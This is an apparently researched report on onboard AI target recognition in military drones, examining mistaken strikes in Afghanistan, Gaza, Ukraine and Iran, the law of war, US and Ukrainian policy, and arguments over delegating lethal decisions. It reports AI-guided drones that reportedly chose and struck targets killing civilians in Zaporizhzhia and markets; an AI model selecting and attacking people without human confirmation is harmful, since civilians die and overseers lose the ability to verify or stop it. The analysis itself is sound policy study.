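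If the test happened as described, it shows that such drones can find and kill people, but it provides almost no evidence of how accurately they identify them. Kokhanovskyy said that everything the drones found in the chosen area would die, so the software needed to do little more than detect a person or a vehicle. Whoever chose the area had in effect already declared everyone in it an enemy. The drones would also have targeted a wounded soldier or a civilian who had stayed behind, and the test had no way to record that as a mistake.

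The accounts also contain too little information to calculate an error rate. Ten drones were launched, and the accounts mention three objects hit. The other drones may have missed, struck wrecks or found nothing. Nobody has reported how many soldiers and vehicles were in the area, so the share that the drones missed is unknown. The accounts do not mention a survey of the area just before the attack. Without one, the later flights could not rule out that earlier shelling had destroyed the truck. Even if someone had confirmed that all three were correct targets, the sample would be too small to show that the error rate is low, because a system that picks the wrong target 63% of the time would still get three right in a row about one time in twenty.

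The unit apparently did not repeat the experiment. One academic interviewed by *New Scientist* took this to mean that keeping humans involved had proved more effective. But Ukraine's rules, the cost of ten drones or fear of hitting Ukrainian troops could equally explain why the unit did not repeat it.

Small Wars Journal adds that drones without a data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds, making it hard to establish afterwards whom they attacked and why. The same problem affects lock-on strikes that finish after the crew loses the video. Unless another drone is filming, the crew knows which target it chose but not what the drone hit, and the explosion is likely to destroy any images stored on a one-way attack drone.

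## Investigations of strikes that killed the wrong people

When a drone has a crew, several people watch its video and communicate by radio and typed message, so after a mistaken strike investigators can compare their words with the recording. This lets investigators separate errors of sight, in which the viewers could not make out what was in front of the camera, from errors of interpretation, in which they saw it but misunderstood it. A model on the drone could correct some errors of sight, but it could do much less about errors of interpretation, which caused most of the harm in Uruzgan, Kabul and Gaza.

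### The Uruzgan convoy

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, two SUVs and a pickup truck drove through Uruzgan province in southern Afghanistan carrying more than 30 civilians, including shopkeepers, students and men hoping to find work in Iran. Nearby, a US Special Forces team was waiting for first light to search the village of Khod. The team had overheard a radio call for fighters to gather and suspected that the vehicles were bringing them. After a Predator drone had watched the vehicles for about three and a half hours, the team's commander ordered two helicopters to attack. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

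The commander could not see the vehicles himself. Before ordering a strike, he had to establish that the people in them carried weapons and posed an imminent threat. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* explains that the evidence came from the drone's crew in Nevada and a team of video analysts, called screeners, in Florida. The screeners could not speak to the commander. They typed messages to the crew, who decided what to pass on by radio.

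In *Kill Chain*, Cockburn describes an infrared camera 14,000 feet up that could usually keep only two of the three vehicles in view. Zooming out even slightly lost the detail. The video usually reached Nevada two seconds late, sometimes five, and one soldier on the ground called the version he received "crap, full of static and crackling". When the convoy stopped at a river, six or seven women got out with the men, but on the screen the men and women all looked like the same warm blobs.

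Failing to identify the women was therefore mainly a visual error, but the wording of the reports made it worse. The crew told the ground team that the screeners had counted 21 "military-aged males" and no females. The video did not show enough to tell men from women, so it supported only a count of adults. A model that could output "person, sex unknown" would have been more accurate than this human report.

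Two boys, aged three and four, were among the dead, and the screeners did see children before the strike. They reported at least one child beside an SUV and then two. The drone's camera operator swore and said he doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but slow to report a rifle. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction from the investigation file, traces how the report changed. The pilot passed it on as two "possible children". About two hours later the crew described them as early teens, and after an update from the screeners the description changed to a single adolescent. According to Cockburn, nobody told the helicopter crews about any children.

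By contrast, the crew readily passed on a report of a "possible rifle". When people got out without visible guns, the crew assumed they had left them in the vehicles, and it interpreted cold patches on the passengers' chests as a sign of weapons under their clothes. If a crew treats not seeing a gun as evidence of a hidden one, no video can convince it that people are unarmed.

The most important error was about where the convoy was heading, which could be determined without image detail. The vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres from Khod at the start of the watch and about 15 kilometres away when the helicopters struck. The screeners wrote that the convoy was too far from the American force to be flanking it. The crew never relayed this message, because the pilot thought that assuming an attack was safer for the soldiers on the ground. At Bagram, a senior Special Operations officer watching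 the same video believed the vehicles were still closing in on Khod. Investigators later pointed out to him that an icon in the corner of the screen had shown their direction of travel.

Other people drew better conclusions from the same feed. A military lawyer at Kandahar considered its resolution "fairly poor" and reasoned that anyone the screeners could recognize as a child must be quite young. He saw nothing hostile in the video and advised a show of force instead of a strike. The officers around him agreed to send helicopters to stop and search the convoy, but the commander near Khod ordered the strike without knowing about the plan. The lawyer's account calls for some caution because he gave it after everyone knew that the passengers were civilians, and he contradicted himself about whether the convoy had posed an imminent threat. But the officers planned to stop the vehicles before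 the strike happened, so a better decision was possible even with poor video.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, blamed how people interpreted what they saw more than how well they could see it. He found that the drone crew had ignored or played down anything suggesting that the convoy was not an attacking force, and that the command posts had failed to analyse the situation. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quotes him describing the crew's reporting as "inaccurate and unprofessional". According to Cockburn, a later Air Force inquiry accepted that the crew had caused confusion about the adolescents but put much of the blame on poor supervision by the Special Operations command.

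An onboard model might have marked the small figures by the SUV, since it would have worked from frames that no radio link had damaged. But trained people had already correctly reported children, and the crew argued with them. The crew might have trusted a machine's label more, since people in experiments readily deferred to a robot, but they would then have been as ready to trust a false "rifle" label on a warm patch of seat. The most useful software would have been a running display of the distance between the convoy and Khod, which a computer can calculate from the drone's position and camera angle without recognizing any objects.

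A clear feed would probably have helped more. The women who escaped from the vehicles waved brightly coloured scarves, and according to the Los Angeles Times a helicopter crew stopped firing when it saw the bright clothing. The drone crew also began to ask whether the people were wearing burqas. It was daylight by then, and the helicopters were much closer than the drone. A similar view at the river would have shown women and children getting out to pray. Even that might not have prevented the attack, because more than three hours earlier the ground team had told an aircraft overhead that it intended to destroy the vehicles. It said this only six minutes after it saw them flash their lights at each other.

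The helicopter crews stopped firing when the survivors waved because they understood the gesture, even though they had heard nothing about women being present. A fully autonomous drone that detected only vehicles and people would have had no basis for stopping.

### The white Corolla in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, US forces were evacuating people from Kabul airport, where a bomber had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans three days earlier. They had intelligence that Islamic State's Afghan branch was planning another attack, probably with a white Toyota Corolla. Drones followed one such car for eight hours before a missile destroyed it in a courtyard. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) confirmed that the strike killed three men and seven children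 and that neither the car nor its driver had posed any risk to US forces.

U.S. Central Command (2021) said in its briefing on the strike that as many as six Reaper drones had watched the building where the surveillance began. The operators could follow the car, count the men who got in and out, and see them carry bags and load containers. They recognized almost all of this correctly but misjudged what some of it meant. *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike* (Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that they thought a black bag held explosives because the airport bomber had used a black backpack, and that they took canisters in the boot for bombs. The bag held a laptop belonging to Ahmadi's boss, and the canisters were most likely water containers.

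A sharper image would not have settled either question, because a closed bag looks the same whether it holds a laptop or a bomb, and a full container looks the same whether it holds water or something else. A perfectly accurate onboard model would have labeled the objects "bag" and "container", and the operators would have drawn the same conclusion from those labels as they did from the video.

Eight hours of watching should have given the operators time to discover their mistake, but it seems to have made them surer. The arithmetic of evidence shows how this can happen. Each observation should change the odds that the driver is a bomber by a ratio:

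new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this if he is a bomber) / (chance of seeing this if he is not).

Suppose operators start with even odds that they are watching a bomber, then see five ordinary events, such as a stop at an office or a man putting jugs in the boot. If an aid worker is as likely to do these things as a bomber, every likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even however long they watch. If the operators treat each event as twice as typical of a bomber, the odds reach 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%, without any real evidence. The Inspector General called this *confirmation bias*, the habit of reading new information as support for an existing belief. Unlike automation bias, it does not require the false belief to come from a machine.

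The belief began with the building where the car first attracted attention. In September 2021, Central Command maintained that the building belonged to Islamic State and that someone fired rockets from there the next day. Savage and colleagues report that it was the home of the aid organisation's director. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Inspector General, saw no reason to doubt the intelligence. Janes reports him saying that the failure was probably in linking the intelligence to that particular house and car. A vision model can identify a white Corolla, but it cannot tell from the video whether that car is the one the intelligence refers to.

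The second error, in the courtyard, did involve sight. The strike cell, which directed the attack, reported two adult men there, one inside the car and one outside. When the cell reviewed the footage after hearing of civilian deaths, it found a few partly hidden figures moving. The released video shows what may be a short figure in white beside a taller one in black about two and a half minutes before the explosion. Said found that a child was visible two minutes before the launch, but according to the NZ Herald, he told reporters that "you have to be looking for it".

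The camera angle was part of the difficulty. If a camera looks down at an angle *e* below the horizontal, a standing person of height *h* appears only *h* cos *e* tall in the picture. The apparent heights of a 1.75-metre adult and a 1.20-metre child differ by 48 centimetres when *e* is 30 degrees, but by only 10 centimetres when it is 80 degrees. The onboard model would have had the same trouble, because the angle reduces this difference before the video is compressed. Two drones filmed the final minutes. The one with the better view into the courtyard recorded in black and white at lower resolution, while the one with the sharper colour camera had a poor angle.

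Even so, the courtyard strike is the best argument for onboard software in any of these cases. The Dallas Express reports that analysts reviewed the recording frame by frame within a few hours and found that at least three children had died. A detector as slow as the one Xu tested, at 4.5 frames per second, would have processed about 540 frames in the two minutes before launch, unaffected by anyone's expectation that the courtyard was empty. A box around any third person, child or adult, would have contradicted the report of two men and might have prompted a delay. This is only a possibility, because the detectors in Kempten often missed people about ten pixels tall.

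A person with a clear feed whose only task was to look for bystanders could have served the same purpose. This is consistent with Said's recommendations, which called for procedures against confirmation bias and a review of how crews check for civilians before a strike. The published summary does not list better cameras among them. Neither a second observer nor a detector would have shown that Ahmadi was an aid worker, so at best they would have saved his family and left him under suspicion.

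### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On 1 April 2024, Israeli drone strikes in Gaza hit three vehicles of the charity World Central Kitchen and killed seven aid workers. One of the dead was Australian, and Australia appointed Mark Binskin, a former head of its armed forces, to examine Israel's response. The *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024), published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), names the dead, including three British guards who protected the team.

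The New Arab's *Australia blames 'serious failures' for lethal Israeli strike on WCK aid convoy* reports that a surveillance drone picked out the vehicles because some of the charity's security escort carried guns. Israeli commanders wrongly concluded that the armed men were Hamas fighters who had hijacked the convoy. Because the guns were real, a model trained to find armed people would have confirmed the observation that led to the strike, perhaps with a high and well-calibrated score.

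Picture quality may also have hidden the charity's logo on the vehicles' roofs, since the attack came at night, when a thermal camera would hardly have shown the paint. An operator with a clear colour picture could have read the name, and so could an onboard model with a suitable camera if its developers had taught it what the logo meant. Recognising the charity might have weakened the hijacking theory, though hijackers could also have been riding in a marked vehicle.

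The video could not show the decisive fact, which was that the charity had agreed its movements with the Israeli military in advance. The people who attacked the convoy had not read the plan. The Australian Foreign Minister's *Special Adviser report on Israel's response to the IDF strikes* (2024) lists the causes as serious failures to follow procedures, mistaken identification and errors in decision-making. AAP, an Australian news agency, adds that Binskin found confirmation bias here too, and that he believed nobody had deliberately targeted the aid workers. The watchers saw armed men in an aid convoy and chose the wrong one of two explanations, so the mistaken identification was an error of interpretation.

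Better software might have helped by comparing the convoy's position with the registered plan and warning the commanders of a match. This would be a database lookup and would not need video. A fully autonomous drone without the plan would have had even less information than the commanders, because it could not have telephoned anyone to ask about the convoy, as they could have. Instead, according to Binskin, the strikes came in relatively quick succession, which left little time to reconsider after the first vehicle.

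### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

People chose the target in these three strikes, but Ukrainian investigators say that software made the final choice in an attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reported their findings in The New York Times. A small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, whom The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

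According to the investigators, human operators had programmed the drone to fly to this particular petrol station. When the drone got close, its software was to choose an object there that it had learned to recognize, most likely a propane tank, and steer into it. The evidence for this account varies in strength, as the table shows. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news site, sets out most of it.

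| What investigators reported | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| The drones had no antennas | A drone flying to fixed coordinates needs none either |
| None of a group of about six drones transmitted radio signals | The same |
| They carried a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots | The computer might only handle navigation |
| The computer held images of the terrain | These serve to follow landmarks, whoever picks the target |
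| Its code was readable and named classes of target such as propane tanks | Hard to explain unless the software looked for them |

The lack of antennas and radio signals is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but much weaker evidence of how it chose its target. The case for machine selection depends mainly on the code, which the officials say they could read because it was unencrypted. Journalists did not check the code independently. Reporters for The New York Times saw the wreckage of two other drones and photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The accounts also differ on whether the computer with the readable code came from that drone or from others of its kind.

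Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), The Insider and Meduza relay the newspaper's account, so they don't independently confirm it. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians, but exaggerating the danger of drones that select their own targets could also work against it, because it tests such drones in Crimea, as its former defence minister acknowledged. On balance the account is credible, though exactly what the drone was aiming for is an inference.

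The drone failed to get round a building near the station, and nothing in the account suggests that the software mistook one thing for another. In the terms used for the Ukrainian strike figures, the drone failed to reach the target after choosing it. A Ukrainian drone expert told Kramer that the developers had trained the system in virtual reality. If so, its steering might have been less reliable in the real world, just as detectors trained on simulated images do worse on real ones, but the published evidence does not establish why the drone hit the wall.

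A better onboard model would have made little moral difference and could have made the outcome worse. If the drone had flown round the building and found the propane tank, the explosion might have been much larger. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing these drones on pumps and tanks at petrol stations, as well as on military recruitment centres. More accurate recognition would not have made this strike lawful, because the people who launched the drone had already chosen a civilian target.

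For the same reason, a pilot with a clear feed could have helped only by refusing to strike. A pilot could have seen the student running and turned the drone away, which the drone could not do on its own, as far as anyone has reported. But PBS News' *Ukraine hit a Russian oil refinery for the second time* reports that Russian forces have increasingly attacked Ukrainian petrol stations, so human control has not generally protected such places.

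### The V2U and the markets

Zaporizhzhia may not have been the first such attack on civilians. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports that the Russian V2U drone had already attacked groups of people, including at markets. The V2U searches for, recognizes and attacks targets without a radio link.

This evidence is much weaker. The entry's summary is AI-generated and based on six articles from Ukrainian outlets in the last week of September 2025. Several of them cite the same commentator, known as "Flash", so they are not six independent sources. The entry gives no date, place or casualty count for any market attack, and it mentions no wreckage or code linking the software to the choice of target.

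Even if the attacks happened as described, their cause is unknown. The software might have mistaken shoppers for soldiers, an error that better training could reduce. It might have been designed to target any group of people, in which case a more accurate detector would have found more shoppers. Or an operator might have picked the market before launch. In any of these cases, a person watching a clear feed would have recognized the market and could have called off the attack if they wanted to spare civilians.

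### The school in Minab

The deadliest of these strikes came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, when a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. As far as early reports show, no operator was watching video in the final minutes, and no role has been reported for target recognition on the weapon.

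The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the school had been inside the installation's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. In March 2026, people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had prepared the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. The Pentagon had not yet given an official explanation, so this account of the cause was provisional. Members of Congress asked whether the Maven Smart System had helped to select the school, and former military officials blamed people who had failed to keep the system's data up to date.

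If the preliminary findings are right, the missile hit the building its planners had chosen, so better video recognition on board might not have corrected the error. A camera that compared the view ahead with a stored picture of the target would have found a match, and the missile would have continued. A more capable model might have detected a playground, but the system would have had to be authorized to override its instructions, and a school roof can look much like an office roof from above.

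Someone with a clear and recent picture could have corrected the error before launch. The dividing wall had been visible from space for at least nine years, and the school had its own website. Machine vision software that compares satellite images over time could also have flagged the change for an analyst. It would have run far from the battlefield, without jamming or the need to decide within seconds, but its result would still have had to reach the target list.

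### Causes without rates

These investigations are good evidence of how strikes go wrong but say almost nothing about how often they do, because an inquiry begins with a disaster that somebody noticed. No one opens an inquiry when an operator correctly decides that a truck is harmless, and few people investigate when a cautious crew lets an enemy convoy pass. The cases therefore include false alarms, hardly any misses, and no correct decisions.

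Reported errors don't show whether crews or autonomous drones kill the wrong people more often unless the total number of strikes is also known. If crews killed the wrong people in 100 of 10,000 strikes and autonomous drones did so in two of 50, the press would have far more human errors to report, but the crews' error rate would be 1% and the drones' 4%. With different totals, the same error counts could favour the drones. Nobody has published the totals for Ukraine, and the record of errors in American strikes is incomplete. The New York Times studied the Pentagon's files on civilian casualties and found that failings were rarely acknowledged in public and, when they were, tended to be described as uncommon. Savage and colleagues add that the files contain repeated examples of confirmation bias like that in Kabul. Confirmation bias therefore seems common among the recorded errors, but these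 examples don't show what share of all strikes went wrong because of it.

Witnesses also have reasons to prefer one explanation over another. When McHale asked a Special Forces major why he had been slow to report the civilian deaths in Uruzgan, although the drone had shown them, the major compared the drone's picture to the rug on the floor. The lawyer at Kandahar agreed that the picture was poor, but blaming it also suited the major, because his own conduct was in question.

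Investigators have less evidence when a strike is autonomous. McHale's team interviewed more than 50 people and had a transcript of the drone crew's conversation, so they could learn that a correct report of children had come in and who had doubted it. Said interviewed 29 people about the Kabul strike. The computer in Zaporizhzhia showed which objects its software was looking for, but the published accounts don't include what the software detected on its last approach, or with what confidence.

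## What law and policy require, and what testing could prove

Investigators of a mistaken strike compare what the attackers did before firing with what the rules required. The main international rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. National policies also limit how much of the decision attackers may leave to software, and some were under revision in 2026. None of these rules sets a required level of accuracy for an operator or an onboard model, so the dispute over delegating identification to software is partly about how much proof of accuracy is enough.

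### The duty to verify and the rule on doubt

Article 57 of the Protocol requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise harm to civilians, and call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Under Article 50, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 applies a similar presumption to places such as houses and schools.

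Ukraine and Russia are parties to the Protocol. The United States is not, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. A July 2023 revision of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, so degraded video excuses a weaker check only when a stronger one is not practically possible. When jamming blacks out the screen, the operator cannot study the target on it, but it may still be feasible to send a second drone, wait for a still image or ask headquarters whether a convoy is due. A commander who has done all of this and still does not know whose truck it is must then apply the rule on doubt, since a bad link does not make an unidentified truck a lawful target.

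The Protocol sets no percentage threshold for doubt. Britain declared when it ratified the Protocol in 1998 that Article 50 applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information, and that the article does not override the duty to protect one's own troops. Other readings leave less room for error. On any reading, a model's confidence score does not measure legal doubt, because even a calibrated score of 0.99 for "truck" does not show whether the truck is carrying ammunition or flour.

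Both duties fall on people. If software will choose the target after launch, the people who launch the drone have to do their verifying beforehand, without seeing the target. They can find out what normally moves in the search area, set limits on time and place, and rely on tests of how the model behaves in such conditions. Test results therefore matter much more legally for a drone that chooses its own targets than for one whose operator looks at each target.

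### What American policy allows

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the phrase was ambiguous in the original 2012 version and remains so in the revision. Paul Scharre explains in an annotated copy from the think tank CNAS (2023) that changing the wording would have been very significant because it had become central to the American position in UN talks.

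The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz told reporters when the revision appeared (Breaking Defense, 2023). Horowitz led the Pentagon office responsible for the revision and also co-wrote the aircraft-identification experiments. Earlier policy did not require a "human in the loop" either, and never used the phrase, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out. The rules depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. DefenseScoop (2023) gives missiles that lock on after launch as an example.

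The four ways of dividing the work therefore get different treatment:

| Arrangement | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| The operator steers an attack drone by hand | Probably outside the directive, which leaves out manually guided munitions |
| The operator chooses and the machine keeps lock-on | Semi-autonomous, with no senior review |
| The machine proposes and the operator confirms | Semi-autonomous on an armed drone, outside the directive on an unarmed one |
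| The machine selects and attacks alone | Autonomous, with senior review before development and again before fielding |

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon at each of the two reviews. The exceptions to this requirement are non-lethal weapons used against equipment, and defensive systems that shoot at incoming equipment under an operator's supervision, for example to protect a base or a ship. These exceptions do not cover a drone that hunts for trucks.

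The third row contains a gap because the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons. If an unarmed reconnaissance drone proposes a target and a crew elsewhere fires a missile at it, the recognition software may have shaped the decision more than anything on the missile. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition should also cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons. Their change would cover a program that chose targets without an operator, but perhaps not one that only suggested them, even if operators accepted nearly every suggestion.

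Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons can already run fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because policy forbids that mode. On such a drone, a software setting could determine whether a human must confirm a target, and a crew under heavy jamming would have a strong reason to change it.

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. One of its aims, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the signing, Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if an update shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement (Gallego, 2026).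 The deadline fell in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

Congress may set its own rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, July 2026) reports that a Senate panel approved some on AI and autonomous weapons, but the panel's approval does not make them law.

### Ukraine, the Red Cross and the United Nations

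UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the last stage of an interception. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for autonomous weapons. Both can be true if the ministry has operating rules but the country has no wider policy or law. In that case, the restriction would be fairly easy to lift.

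Manufacturers describe the same practice. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Air Force Times said it leaves the final strike decision to an operator. Matviyuk, the Aero Center director who thought automatic targeting found less than half of targets, said his company does so to protect civilians. These statements are good evidence of what the companies consider acceptable, but weaker evidence of what every unit does at the front. The reported "Terminator mode" test and the trials in Crimea show that some Ukrainians have at least experimented with leaving that decision to the drone.

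Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict. Other autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, operate for a limited time in a limited area where civilians are absent, and remain under the supervision of someone who can intervene. A drone with a working link searching for tanks on an empty plain might meet these limits. A jammed drone searching a road for supply trucks would not, because a truck is not military by nature, civilians use the road and nobody could stop the attack.

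On 21 November 2026, the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia blocked a treaty mandate. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governs such weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for binding rules, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating them.

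The Red Cross said it regretted the outcome and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called the decision a significant step forward. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, states have no common definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, so the experts will also have to agree on what they are regulating. So for at least two years, an army that wants an onboard model to choose targets will face the general law of war and its own national policy, but probably no new treaty.

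### The case for letting the drone decide

In their CSIS analysis, Bondar and Mande make the military argument that most drones become useless when an enemy cuts the link. They add that endless caution carries its own risk, because Russia is using autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from every attack. But they propose experimenting in American training exercises and building thorough evaluation around the software, which supports testing autonomous targeting soon more than using it soon.

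A second argument is that whichever has the better view should decide. Under jamming, that is the onboard model, since the operator may see nothing. The argument is weaker in smoke or darkness. It also assumes that a better image is enough for a better decision, but a model with a perfect view of the truck may still lack the list of aid convoys due that morning.

Supporters also compare the drone with the weapon an army might use instead. The United States argued in a 2018 paper to the UN talks that automated target identification could make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. If a drone cannot attack on its own, the commander may fire artillery at the place where someone last saw the truck. If the shells land twenty minutes later, a truck travelling at 60 km/h will be 20 kilometres away, and they will hit whatever is there instead. A mine is even less selective, since it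 explodes under a tank or a school bus alike. Yet the American directive requires senior review of a drone that chooses among vehicles and does not apply to mines or unguided shells.

This comparison is the hardest for opponents to answer, because a drone with a flawed detector could easily hit the wrong target less often than a shell fired at an old position. But the comparison only holds if the army would otherwise have fired the shell. If the alternative was to wait, the drone adds an attack. Cheap autonomous drones could also increase the number of attacks. If they hit the wrong target half as often as artillery but an army carried out three times as many strikes, it would hit 50% more wrong targets.

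Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, rejects the usual compromise of keeping a human in the loop. He told UNITED24 Media that it is an illusion because operators are under constant pressure to defer to a fast and authoritative machine. In his example, everyone is happy if the operator correctly agrees with the AI, but correctly disagreeing with it ultimately changes nothing.

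The experiments on confirmation support part of this, since people often switched to the machine's answer even when it was wrong. But cadets who could see the relevant features mostly resisted bad advice. Hoskins's second case also leaves out the people on the ground. If an operator correctly refuses to strike a bus, its passengers live, even if no one at headquarters ever learns that the refusal was right. If a confirmation is worthless because the operator can't see anything, an army can require a usable picture instead of removing the operator.

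### The case for keeping a person

The Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign are the best-known opponents of delegation, but soldiers and weapon makers make some of the same arguments. The first of these arguments is that verifying a target requires context the camera doesn't capture, as the strikes in Kabul and Gaza showed. Supporters can reply that a commander supplies this context before launch by choosing an area where only enemy vehicles should be. This works well for warships in open sea and for some front-line positions, but badly for roads. The commander's information also goes out of date, since someone who checked a road at noon knows little about who will be on it at two. Limits on flight time therefore matter as much as limits on area.

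Opponents also argue that doubt should stop an attack, and that software is bad at detecting when its own output is unreliable. A detector that abstains when its confidence score is low will still make errors when the score is high. A person can doubt a target for reasons nobody programmed, such as the way the passengers are waving. Supporters reply that, in the strikes investigators examined, crews repeatedly explained away evidence that should have made them hesitate, whereas a machine applies its threshold the same way every time. That consistency is valuable only if the score reflects whether the target is lawful, and no detector described so far had been shown to measure that.

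The third argument concerns responsibility. Air Force Times reported that Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at US Central Command, said at a CSIS panel that a commander would ultimately be held responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer". Under the 2026 memorandum, commanders at every level also remain personally accountable in principle, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

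Naming a responsible person does not give that person control, though. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it. A commander who launched an approved drone and honestly expected it to find tanks would probably have committed no crime if it hit a tractor. Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly point out that courts rarely punish human crews for honest mistakes either. But investigators can question a crew and commanders can retrain it, whereas a drone that attacked without an operator leaves much less evidence to learn from.

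Opponents of delegation propose that a drone should abort if it loses its link before anyone has confirmed a target. The 2012 version of the American directive already contained such a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If communications failed, the system could not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 text also requires a weapon to end the attack or request more operator input if it cannot stay within the limits its commander intended. A jammed drone could not contact its operator, so it would have to end the attack.

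When an abort rule stops an attack, the army loses an opportunity and sometimes the drone, the enemy vehicle may go on to kill friendly soldiers, and a cheap jammer reliably protects whoever owns one. Some of these losses are avoidable, because the rule would still allow lock-on attacks in which the operator identified the target before the picture disappeared, and fibre-optic drones have no radio link to lose. Whether the remaining losses are acceptable depends on how often the model would have identified the target correctly.

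### Error rates when targets are rare

In a hypothetical example, an onboard model examines 1,000 vehicles on a road, 20 of which are military. It correctly reports 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly reports 5% of the others as military, which gives 18 correct reports and 49 false ones. In poor conditions, it might report only 60% of the military vehicles and wrongly report 10% of the others, which gives 12 correct reports and 98 false ones.

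In general, if a share *m* of the vehicles are military, *h* is the hit rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then

share of reports that are right = *mh* / [*mh* + (1 − *m*)*f*].

| Military vehicles among 1,000 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Right reports | Wrong reports | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 20 | 60% | 10% | 12 | 98 | 11% |
| 200 | 90% | 5% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
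| 200 | 60% | 10% | 120 | 80 | 60% |

The weaker detector does better in an area where one vehicle in five is military than the stronger one does where only one in fifty is. Good intelligence about where to search can therefore matter more than a better model. A detector that performed well at the front may also do badly on a supply road far behind it, even if the pictures are equally clear.

The equation applies equally to an operator with the same error rates, but a second, independent check changes the outcome. In an earlier example, an operator with a clear picture accepted 95% of correct proposals and 10% of wrong ones. If that operator checked the stronger detector's 18 correct and 49 wrong reports, about 17 correct and 5 wrong would remain, so 78% would be correct. With a smeared picture, the operator accepted 90% of correct proposals and 60% of wrong ones, which would leave about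 16 correct and 29 wrong, or 36% correct. These results are probably too favourable because they assume that the operator doesn't share the model's mistakes.

The same calculation can be used to estimate the effect of the abort rule. Suppose jamming cuts the link on 40 flights before the operator has identified anything, and each drone would otherwise attack the first vehicle its model reports. On the road with 20 military vehicles, the 40 attacks would hit about 11 military vehicles and 29 civilian ones, if every drone reached its target. A commander who knew this could hardly claim to have no doubt. Where 82% of reports were right, the attacks would hit about 33 military vehicles and 7 others, and supporters of delegation would have a stronger case.

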